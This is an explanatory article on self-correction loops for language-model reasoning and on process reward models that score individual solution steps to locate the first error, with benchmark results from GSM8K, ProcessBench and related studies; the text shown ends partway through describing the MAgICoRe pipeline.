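# Solver, Reviewer and Refiner Loops for Language Model Reasoning, and Step-wise Reward Scores for Locating Errors

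## What problem are solver, reviewer and refiner loops meant to solve?

A solver, reviewer and refiner loop is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. One agent, the solver, writes a solution to a problem. A reviewer then describes any faults it finds, and a refiner rewrites the solution using the review. Each pass of review and refinement is called a round, and the rewritten solution can go back to the reviewer for another. The agents may be separate models, but in most early systems they were a single model given different prompts.

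Researchers have tried these loops mainly on mathematics, code and factual questions that take several steps of reasoning. A single mistake in such a task can spoil everything after it, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and bases each on the tokens before it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that such models had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that went wrong soon became unrecoverable. They also introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school math word problems that much of the early work on loops used as a test.

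### Sampling, voting and scoring

We use one GSM8K problem as an example throughout. Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, and the shop sells 4 yogurts for $5.00. How much does he spend in 30 days? A step-by-step solution, or chain of thought, might be: 2 × 30 = 60 yogurts; 60 ÷ 4 = 15 packs; 15 × $5 = $75. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small model's accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give the final answer without writing out the steps.

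A model usually picks each token partly at random, so a second run on the same problem can produce a different solution. Self-consistency runs the model several times and takes the most common answer. If five runs give $75, $75, $37.50, $75 and $150, it takes $75. The idea is that correct solutions agree on the answer even when they reach it by different routes, while wrong solutions tend to give different answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions per question from Google's PaLM-540B and raised its GSM8K accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

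Best-of-k replaces the vote with a reward model, which is a model trained to score solutions. The solver samples k solutions, and the reward model picks the one to keep. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution. Cobbe and colleagues trained an ORM on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. Using it to choose among 100 samples helped about as much as making the solver 30 times larger.

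A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, given the steps before it. Suppose a solution to the yogurt problem has three steps: a pack lasts two days, so yogurt costs $2.50 a day; 30 days need 15 packs; 15 × $2.50 = $37.50. The last step is wrong because it multiplies the number of packs by the price per day. A good ORM would give the whole solution one low score, while a good PRM would score the first two steps high and the last one low, which shows where the first error is. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) favoured process reward models partly because their feedback includes the exact location of a mistake.

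Voting and best-of-k can only choose among solutions the solver has already written, so if all five runs go wrong, neither can produce $75. Refinement is meant to overcome this limit by using a failed solution to write a better one.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two papers from March 2023 made the idea popular. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model M do all the work under three prompts. The first prompt turns the input x into an initial output y₀. A feedback prompt then produces a critique fb₀ of that output, and a refinement prompt produces the next version. After t rounds the step looks like this, where ‖ means joining texts end to end:

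y₍ₜ₊₁₎ = M(refinement prompt ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

The whole history stays in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating old mistakes. Worked examples in the feedback prompt encourage the model to name a specific phrase and how to change it. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds (four at most in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal.

Madaan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The gains were largest where quality is a matter of taste or coverage. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6, and its score for writing text that includes 20 to 30 given words rose from 15 to 45. In code optimisation, the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%.

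Mathematics was the exception. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. Scores barely changed because ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. When Madaan and colleagues let the loop refine only the wrong answers, GPT-3.5 gained almost five points.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns the score into a short written lesson. The actor then starts the task again with the last one to three lessons in its prompt. Shinn and colleagues reported gains of 22 points on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and 20 points on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On HumanEval, a test of writing short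 Python programs, Reflexion scored 91.0%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone.

These results depend heavily on where the evaluator got its score. For programs, the model wrote and ran its own unit tests, which gave it real information about whether the code worked. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, the full method solved 68% and the plain model 60%. Without the tests, the loop solved only 52%, because the agent could not determine when its program was already right and kept editing it. Bad tests also did harm. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion scored 77.1% on MBPP, below the plain model's 80.1%. For HotPotQA, the evaluator compared the answer with the correct one between attempts, which is a better check than model-written tests.

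### The challenge of 2023

That last detail became the centre of a dispute. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without such help. They defined intrinsic self-correction as a model trying to correct its first response with no feedback from people, tools, other models or an answer key. They used three prompts, which told the model to answer the question, review its answer, and then answer again given the review. They ran up to two rounds on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotPotQA. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they also ran a version that stopped as soon as the answer matched the key.

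| Model | Dataset | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | Stopping by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotPotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotPotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
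| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

*Accuracy in percent, from Huang and colleagues.*

After two rounds, accuracy is lower in every row than it was at the start, though some of the drops are small. HotPotQA had only 100 questions, and models other than GPT-3.5 answered samples of 200 from each of the other datasets, so GPT-4's four-point loss on GSM8K in the first round amounts to eight questions. The drop across every row is more persuasive than any single figure.

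The last column shows why earlier papers had found gains. When the answer key decides when to stop, the loop never changes a right answer, so its score can't fall. This setup has no use outside of testing, since anyone who has the answer key doesn't need the model. It is also a large advantage on multiple-choice questions. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a solver that guessed among the options it had not yet tried would correct half of its wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88% with no reasoning at all, and its measured score was 89.7%. The same guessing would raise GPT-4 to 91%, but it scored only 85.5%.

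The yogurt problem comes from this paper, and it shows the opposite failure. GPT-3.5 first gave the correct answer, $75. When told to review its answer and find problems with it, the model reported a mistake, multiplied $2.50 by 15, and changed its answer to $37.50. That instruction presumes there is a problem to find, which seems to have contributed to the error. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings. When they told GPT-4-Turbo only to verify whether its answer was correct, its GSM8K accuracy fell just slightly, from 91.5% to 91.0%. Careful wording could therefore remove most of the harm in that case, but it did not improve accuracy.

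Huang and colleagues separately objected to one of Self-Refine's successes, the task of writing text that includes a list of given words. The original first prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them, while the feedback prompt asked which were missing. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the words, compared with 67.0% for Self-Refine after correction. Three rounds of self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1%. They argued that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct, and recommended feedback from outside sources instead, such as program execution, search engines and trained verifiers.

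### Three difficulties for later systems

Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) sorted the failures into three kinds: excessive refinement, failure to locate errors, and insufficient refinement. Their system, *MAgICoRe*, has a solver, a reviewer and a refiner.

Excessive refinement means reworking solutions that were already right. Its cost is easy to work out. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before a round, *r* the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that the round makes right) and *d* the damage rate (the share of right answers that it makes wrong). Accuracy after the round is

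a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

and this exceeds *a* only if r/d is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, at 75.9%, the repair rate has to be more than three times the damage rate. For GPT-4, at 95.5%, it has to be more than 21 times as high. The better the solver, the more dangerous it is to send every solution through the loop, and this is a strong argument for refining only the doubtful ones.

When a solution is wrong, the reviewer has to locate the error. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases from mathematics and code in which Self-Refine had failed to improve the output. The feedback pointed to the wrong location in 33% of them and proposed the wrong fix in 61%. The refiner mishandled good feedback in only 6%. The sample is small, but in these cases the review was the weak part of the loop. Scoring each step is one way to strengthen it.

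A loop also needs a way to decide when to stop, because some problems need one round and others need several. Stopping too early leaves errors in place, while running too long makes over-correction (turning right answers into wrong ones) more likely. The experiments with the answer key used it to decide when to stop. A system in actual use needs a substitute, such as a reward model's score or the agreement among several solutions.

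### Self-correction within a single answer

The accuracy figures above all come from models from 2023 or earlier and no longer describe the best models. Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering and to check and revise it as they go, do much of the reviewing and refining within a single answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used a second model to insert an error there, and let the first model continue as if it had written all the text itself. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 still solved 89.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 96.4% without the inserted error. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%.

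*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found the same resilience in nine open-weight reasoning models. The models mostly recovered from false facts, wrong steps and stray Wikipedia paragraphs in their chains of thought, often starting with an expression of doubt such as "Wait". Reasoning models had also become much better at locating errors. On a test of finding the first wrong step in a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored between 17% and 62% depending on the task, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 64% and 92%.

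The 2023 results are therefore best read as findings about specific models, prompts and tasks rather than a universal inability, which is the interpretation given in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But the newer experiments also have limits. Silver and colleagues concede that a model may notice an error planted by another model more easily than one it would make itself, and von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all their models could already solve. Recovering from another model's error on a familiar kind of problem is probably much easier than finding the flaw in an argument that the model itself produced and still judges to be correct.

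## What do step-wise reward scores measure, and how well do they find the first error?

Process reward models (PRMs) usually score each step between 0 and 1. A reviewer that has to name the faulty step needs a low score to mean that the step is wrong. Many PRMs instead estimate the chance that a solver continuing from that step will reach the right answer, so a correct step can score low. The meaning of the scores depends mostly on the PRM's training labels, which come either from people or from an automatic procedure.

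### Labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer alone. Final-answer feedback was enough to reduce the rate of wrong answers, and it needed fewer labels. Reducing the rate of wrong steps required feedback on the steps or an approximation of it. They concluded that step feedback is most useful where the result can't be checked reliably and completely, or where the working itself matters, as in education.

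Lightman and colleagues collected step labels on a much larger scale for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Annotators marked each step good, neutral or bad. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, point out that annotators had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time to qualify, so up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong.

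Training on such labels is simple. The PRM reads the problem and the steps so far, and outputs a score rᵢ for step i. The label yᵢ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and training minimises

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

A score of 0.9 on a bad step adds 2.3 to this sum, while a score of 0.1 adds only 0.1.

PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first bad step because it's hard to say what counts as correct after an error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a step that computes x = 2 when x is 3. The steps after it may apply valid algebra to the wrong number. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether those later steps are correct, but they can agree on which step contains the first error.

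### Labels from completions

Human labels are expensive. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic procedure, which defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. The procedure cuts a solution off after step i and has a language model, the completer, finish it N times. It then compares the N final answers a₁, …, a_N with the known answer a*. There are two ways to turn the result into a label:

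Hard label: yᵢ = 1 if at least one aⱼ equals a*, otherwise 0

Soft label: yᵢ = (number of aⱼ equal to a*) ÷ N

Shao and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, using eight completions per step. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, which fit more easily into the ordinary training setup for language models. To choose among 256 solutions to the same problem, they gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. With this method, DeepSeek-67B reached 47.0% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 45.4% for self-consistency and 45.3% for an outcome reward model.

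The procedure needs no annotators, but it takes a lot of computing. At six steps per solution, 440,000 solutions would take about 21 million completions. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) instead measure how much a step raises a model's probability of the right answer, and subtract how much it raises the probability of some wrong answers. This took 84% less time than sampling completions and generated 98% fewer tokens. It still measures progress towards the answer rather than whether the step is correct.

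### A correct step or a promising one?

The yogurt problem, whose correct answer is $75, shows the difference. The solution below goes wrong at step 3, because 60 ÷ 4 is 15.

| Step | Text | Right completions out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terry eats 2 yogurts a day for 30 days. | 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | That makes 2 × 30 = 60 yogurts. | 7 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 | A pack holds 4, so he needs 60 ÷ 4 = 20 packs. | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
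| 4 | Each pack costs $5.00. | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 5 | He spends 20 × $5.00 = $100. | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

*The completion counts are invented, for illustration.*

A human annotator would mark steps 1 and 2 good, mark step 3 bad and stop there. The soft label also falls sharply at step 3, but it keeps falling afterward. Step 4 copies a true fact from the problem and still gets 0.13, because every completion from that point starts with 20 packs already written down. The hard labels do worse, with the first bad label at step 5, two steps late. The completer corrected the slip in two of its eight attempts, which is enough to make step 3 "good".

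These labels also depend on the completer. A weak completer will often fail on a hard problem even from a correct step, which lowers the label, and a strong one can raise the label by recovering from a wrong step. DeepSeek's R1 recovered from most of the errors that Silver and colleagues inserted into its reasoning, so with R1 as the completer, the soft label would barely distinguish a wrong step from a right one.

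Lucky answers also add noise, because a completion counts as a success if its final answer is right, even when its reasoning is wrong. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with right final answers and found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The last two contain Olympiad-level problems, so a right final answer is weaker evidence of correct steps when the problem is harder.

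Planning puzzles show the difference between the two measures clearly, because a program can compute both exactly. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and pushing a box into a corner can be legal but make the puzzle impossible to finish. A score for correctness should give this move a 1, and a score for the chance of success should give it a 0. Pisano and Navigli used a scale between the two: 0 for an illegal move, 0.25 for a legal move into a dead end, 0.5 for one that will need backtracking, 0.75 for a valid but inefficient one, and 1 for an optimal one. They labeled nearly a million steps in 11 kinds of puzzle with it.

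The better measure depends on the purpose. Searching for an answer requires an estimate of which partial solution is most likely to succeed, so a valid step that leads to a dead end is no use. A reviewer has to identify which step to criticise, and would mislead the refiner by calling a valid step wrong.

Some recent work drops the ambiguity and aims openly at the chance of success. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a reward model so that its output after each token is its best forecast of the final score:

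r(x, y₀…ₖ) = E[r(x, y) | x, y₀…ₖ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the full response and y₀…ₖ is the part written so far. In one test, the response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but had 10 in place of 8. The score fell sharply at the 10, then partly recovered because the numbers after it were correct. The fall shows where the error is, but the model's score is a forecast, and Nikulkov notes that such a forecast does not measure the quality of the text so far.

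### From scores to a location

The reviewer needs a rule for choosing a step from a list of scores. Three simple rules are to choose the step with the lowest score, the first step that scores below a threshold, or the step where the score drops most from the previous one. The table below applies these rules to four invented sets of scores, of the kind that completions would produce.

| Scores for steps 1 to 5 | Situation | True first error | Lowest score | First below 0.5 | Largest drop |
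|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.88, 0.25, 0.13, 0.00 | The yogurt solution | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.38, 0.38, 0.13, 0.13, 0.00 | Hard problem, wrong solution | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.25, 0.38, 0.50, 0.88, 1.00 | Hard problem, right solution | none | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.88, 0.88, 0.25, 0.88, 1.00 | Valid detour, right solution | none | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The lowest score is a poor guide to where the first error is, because the chance of success tends to keep falling after an error. Picking the lowest-scoring step also flags a step even when the solution has no errors. Shao and colleagues used the lowest score only to rank whole solutions, which makes more sense because one bad step anywhere is enough to spoil a solution.

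A threshold allows for the answer "no error", which applies when no step scores below the threshold. If the score is the probability that a step is correct, 0.5 is a natural threshold, because a step scoring below it is more likely wrong than right. A threshold of 0.5 works badly if the score is a chance of success, because even a good first step may score below 0.5 on a hard problem.

Using the change in score between steps corrects for the difficulty of the problem. Nikulkov compares the score at the end of each step with the score at the end of the previous one, using either the difference or the ratio, and treats the step as wrong if the change falls below a threshold. This differs slightly from taking the largest drop, because it picks the first drop that is big enough and can return no error. But a change in the chance of success still doesn't distinguish an error from a valid step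 in an unpromising direction, as in the last row of the table.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use all the scores up to a candidate step. If rₜ is the probability that step t is correct, the probability that the first error is at step j is

p(j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

and the probability of no error is the product of all the scores. Suppose the first three scores are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 would pick step 3. The formula gives step 1 a probability of 0.40, step 2 a probability of 0.27 and step 3 a probability of 0.30, so it would pick step 1. The doubts about the early steps add up, whereas a threshold ignores them. Whether this helps depends on how well the scores match real frequencies of error.

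### How well PRMs do on ProcessBench

ProcessBench is the standard test of how well models find the first error. Zheng and colleagues built it from 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. A model under test has to name the first wrong step or declare the solution free of errors. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, in rising order of difficulty. Step sizes varied widely between solutions, so Zheng and colleagues had another model redo the paragraph breaks. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then marked the first error, using a reference solution. Each solution had up to five annotators, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% on which no three agreed. The benchmark therefore leaves out many solutions where the location of the first error is debatable, and a model would probably do worse on an unfiltered set.

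The main measure is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two accuracies. One is the share of faulty solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and the other is the share of fully correct solutions that it passes as correct. Take a 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K. On Omni-MATH it found the first error in 29.8% of faulty solutions and passed 86.1% of correct ones, which gives

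F1 = 2 × 29.8 × 86.1 ÷ (29.8 + 86.1) = 44.3

The ordinary average would be 58.0. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two figures, and a model that passed every solution would have a harmonic mean of 0.

| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PRMs that output a score** | | | | | |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
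| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 26.6 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| **PRMs that write a judgement first** | | | | | |
| R-PRM-7B | 70.4 | 80.7 | 76.9 | 63.8 | 60.1 |
| GenPRM-7B | 74.3 | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| GPRM-14B | 75.8 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 |
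| **General models with a prompt** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

*F1 scores on ProcessBench. The figures for the two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models come from Nikulkov, the rest from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*.*

In 2024 the open PRMs did badly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General models prompted to criticise the solution step by step did better, and so did the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K. PRMs have since improved a great deal, with the F1 score on Omni-MATH rising from 23.8 for Math-Shepherd to 75.3 for GPRM-14B. But none of the PRMs in the table matches o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024 and did not train specifically for this test. Among the PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has the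 highest average, ahead of the newest PRM, which is much smaller.

The kind of label used in training may also affect the scores. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a PRM built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on Math-Shepherd's completion labels. It scored 62.5 on GSM8K, close to the 68.2 of the PRM800K version in the table, but only 7.7 on Omni-MATH, compared with 44.3. Math-Shepherd and PRM800K contain different solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

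A second experiment by Jia and colleagues is harder to explain away, because it keeps the solutions the same. They trained one PRM on Math-Shepherd's solutions with completion labels. For another they threw the step labels away and kept only whether each final answer was right. The PRM gives each step t a probability pₜ that an error has occurred by then, and the method combines these into one probability for the whole solution:

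P(error) = Σₜ wₜ pₜ, where wₜ is proportional to exp(pₜ/α)

The weights favour the steps with the highest error probabilities, since one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong, and a smaller α shifts more weight to those steps. Taking the maximum instead failed, because the PRM learned to give meaningful scores only at the last step. The weighted version, which uses no step labels, reached an average F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for completion labels. Jia and colleagues chose α using the MATH part of ProcessBench, which gave them a slight advantage, but their method also led on GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

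Alibaba's Qwen team reached a similar view of completion labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). According to Pisano and Navigli, the team's remedy was to keep the completion method but have a second language model check each step. The two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models come from this work, and their scores suggest that completions can help with labelling when something else checks for correctness.

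A PRM that measures the chance of success should raise more false alarms on harder problems, where even a correct start often leads to a wrong answer. Some PRMs do, which is further evidence that they measure this chance. Math-Shepherd accepted 91.7% of correct solutions on GSM8K but 71.1% on the harder OlympiadBench. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, trained with roughly the same method, fell from 98.4% to 51.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, trained on human labels, fell only from 95.3% to 87.3%. But another PRM trained on PRM800K, built on the older Llemma-7B, fell from 71.0% to 25.1%, so the underlying model matters too.

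False alarms are a bigger problem in a loop than the F1 score reflects. Suppose a solver gets 90 out of 100 Olympiad-level solutions fully right. A reviewer with GPRM-14B's rates on OlympiadBench would find the exact error in about 7 of the 10 faulty solutions and raise a false alarm on about 20 of the 90 correct ones. At o1-mini's rates, the figures would be 8 and 4. With a strong solver, most of the steps a typical PRM flags would be correct, and each false alarm could lead the refiner to damage a right answer.

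A PRM's accuracy at best-of-k selection is a poor guide to how well it locates errors. Gadetsky and colleagues used several PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions on three sets of mathematics problems. Math-Shepherd-7B reached an average accuracy of 60.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 60.6%, although their ProcessBench averages are 31.5 and 73.5. To pick a good solution, a PRM only has to rank it above the bad ones, for whatever reason. The PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues trained without labels reached 60.1%, and its ProcessBench scores ranged from 58.3 on GSM8K to 39.8 on Omni-MATH.

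### Writing a judgement before scoring

A conventional PRM produces its score in a single pass, so it cannot redo a calculation. A generative PRM writes out an analysis of the step before judging it. R-PRM, GenPRM and GPRM are generative. On the hardest problems, GenPRM and GPRM beat every conventional PRM of similar size in the table, and R-PRM beats all of them except Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. GenPRM and GPRM also lose much less accuracy as the problems get harder.

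R-PRM and GenPRM analyse each step afresh. GPRM, from Zhang and colleagues, takes more input: the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and the steps that follow. It then writes four short checks on whether the step agrees with the earlier ones, whether later steps use it reasonably, whether it still serves the original problem, and whether its logic and arithmetic are correct. Finally, it judges the step correct or incorrect and adds that verdict to the input for the next step.

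Without the later steps, the model located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With them, it named the wrong step in 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reasoning models often trying something doubtful and then building on it or correcting it. A PRM given only the steps up to the doubtful one may mark it as the first error. Including the later steps requires no extra generation when the solution is already complete, as it is when a reviewer receives it. In a search, the system has to finish a partial solution before it can score the step.

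Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, deal with corrections by changing what the score means. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: a break probability αₜ, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability βₜ, that it fixes an earlier error. The probability that the reasoning is sound after step t is then

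pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ

As an invented example, if this probability is 0.95 and the next step has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1, it falls to about 0.20. If the step after that withdraws the mistake, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.7, it rises to about 0.75. A refiner doesn't need to fix a mistake that the solution has already corrected, so in a long chain of thought, the first unresolved error may be a better target than the first error. ProcessBench only requires models to identify the first error.

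PRMBench, a 2025 benchmark, breaks down step judgement by type of fault, including redundant steps and circular reasoning. The models rank in a different order on this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report scores of 74.6 for GPRM-14B, 68.8 for o1-mini, 67.4 for GenPRM-7B, 65.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 47.0 for Math-Shepherd-7B. GPRM may lead partly because it was trained on solutions with planted errors of specific types. Part of the difference also comes from redundancy, where GPRM's smaller 4B version scores 68.2 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 49.0. A redundant step doesn't harm the answer, so a model can be good at finding errors and still score badly on redundancy.

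Newer general models are much better at judging steps, but finding the first error remains harder than judging steps one at a time. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) tested five models on 100 logic solutions of seven to ten steps. They planted an error in each solution, used a symbolic prover to confirm that the wrong step didn't follow from the steps before it, and recomputed the rest of the solution from the error.

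| Model | Steps judged correctly | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |

*From Chi and Wang.*

Much of the gap arises because a model must judge every step up to the first error correctly to find it. If that error is at step 4 and the model's mistakes are independent, a model with 86.6% accuracy per step will find it 56% of the time, which is close to GPT-5's result. At 94.1% accuracy per step, it will find the error 78% of the time. Longer solutions therefore need much higher accuracy per step. Per-step accuracy doesn't fully explain the ranking, however, as Kimi-K2.5 judged slightly more steps correctly than DeepSeek-V3.2 but found far fewer first errors.

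Evidence is more limited outside mathematics and logic. Zhang and colleagues tested GPRM-14B without further training on records of AI agents doing household tasks, shopping online and answering research questions. It found the earliest mistake in 54.0% of cases. GPT-4.1 found it in 28.0% with a direct prompt and in 45.0% with a purpose-built debugging method.

### Steps in a research proof

The steps in a word problem are roughly the lines of the solution, but a research proof has no such obvious units. Someone has to decide what its steps are before anyone can find the first wrong one. One sentence may contain three inferences, another may only fix notation, and a third may rest on a theorem that the reader has to look up in another paper.

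*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) uses a language model agent that splits a proof into the smallest deductions it can find as it checks. The agent makes sure that every sentence with mathematical content appears in at least one deduction, and splits a step again if it turns out to contain several inferences. For each step, it then tries to write a fuller version of the same argument, sorting what the argument uses into three groups: Γ for statements from the proof that are in force at that point, Σ for results from outside the proof, and T for trivial facts and rules of logic. The step is valid if its conclusion follows from Γ and Σ using T.

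Each step starts as open. It is marked verified once the fuller argument is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source. It is marked flawed only if the agent can identify a specific problem, such as a false statement or a misused theorem, and a second check confirms that the problem is more than a quibble. The agent accepts the proof when all steps are verified. It rejects the proof after a confirmed flaw or five attempts in a row without progress.

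Sun tested this on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a set of research-level problems, with expert verdicts on each. A checker had to give the right verdict and, for a flawed proof, identify a step that was at fault. GPT-5.4, prompted to judge each proof as a whole, got 16 of 21 right on average, while the step-checking agent got 18. The agent caught all 10 flawed proofs but accepted only 8 of the 11 sound ones.

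A much simpler method also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, catching 9 of the flawed proofs and accepting 9 of the sound ones. It split each proof into single sentences and had the same underlying model check them in order, without the three groups or the record of open steps. On this evidence, checking a proof in small pieces helps, but it's unclear whether the careful definition of a step adds anything beyond stricter standards. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when simply told to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen discussions of these problems in training, which is plausible because the material is public, but hard to prove.

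The agent rejected three proofs that experts correctly judged sound, but it was right that each left something out. One proof treated a certain group as linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices. Specialists in that area take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it. The other two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. Those entries aren't zero in practice, but the matrix's stated definition allowed zeros. Whether such a step counts as the first error depends on what the proof may assume its reader knows, a difficulty that word problems don't have.

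## How does a loop guided by step scores run from first sample to final answer?

MAgICoRe, the system that Chen and colleagues built in 2024, settles easy problems with a vote and spends review and refinement only on hard ones. For each problem, it works like this:

1. The solver writes 40 solutions.
2. An ORM and a PRM score all of them.
3. A test based on these scores classes the problem as easy or hard. If it is easy, a weighted vote picks the answer and the procedure ends.
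4. If it is hard, the reviewer criticises each of the 40 solutions with the help of the PRM's step scores, and the refiner rewrites each one.
5. The ORM scores the 40 rewritten solutions, and the system keeps the best 40 of the 80 it now has.
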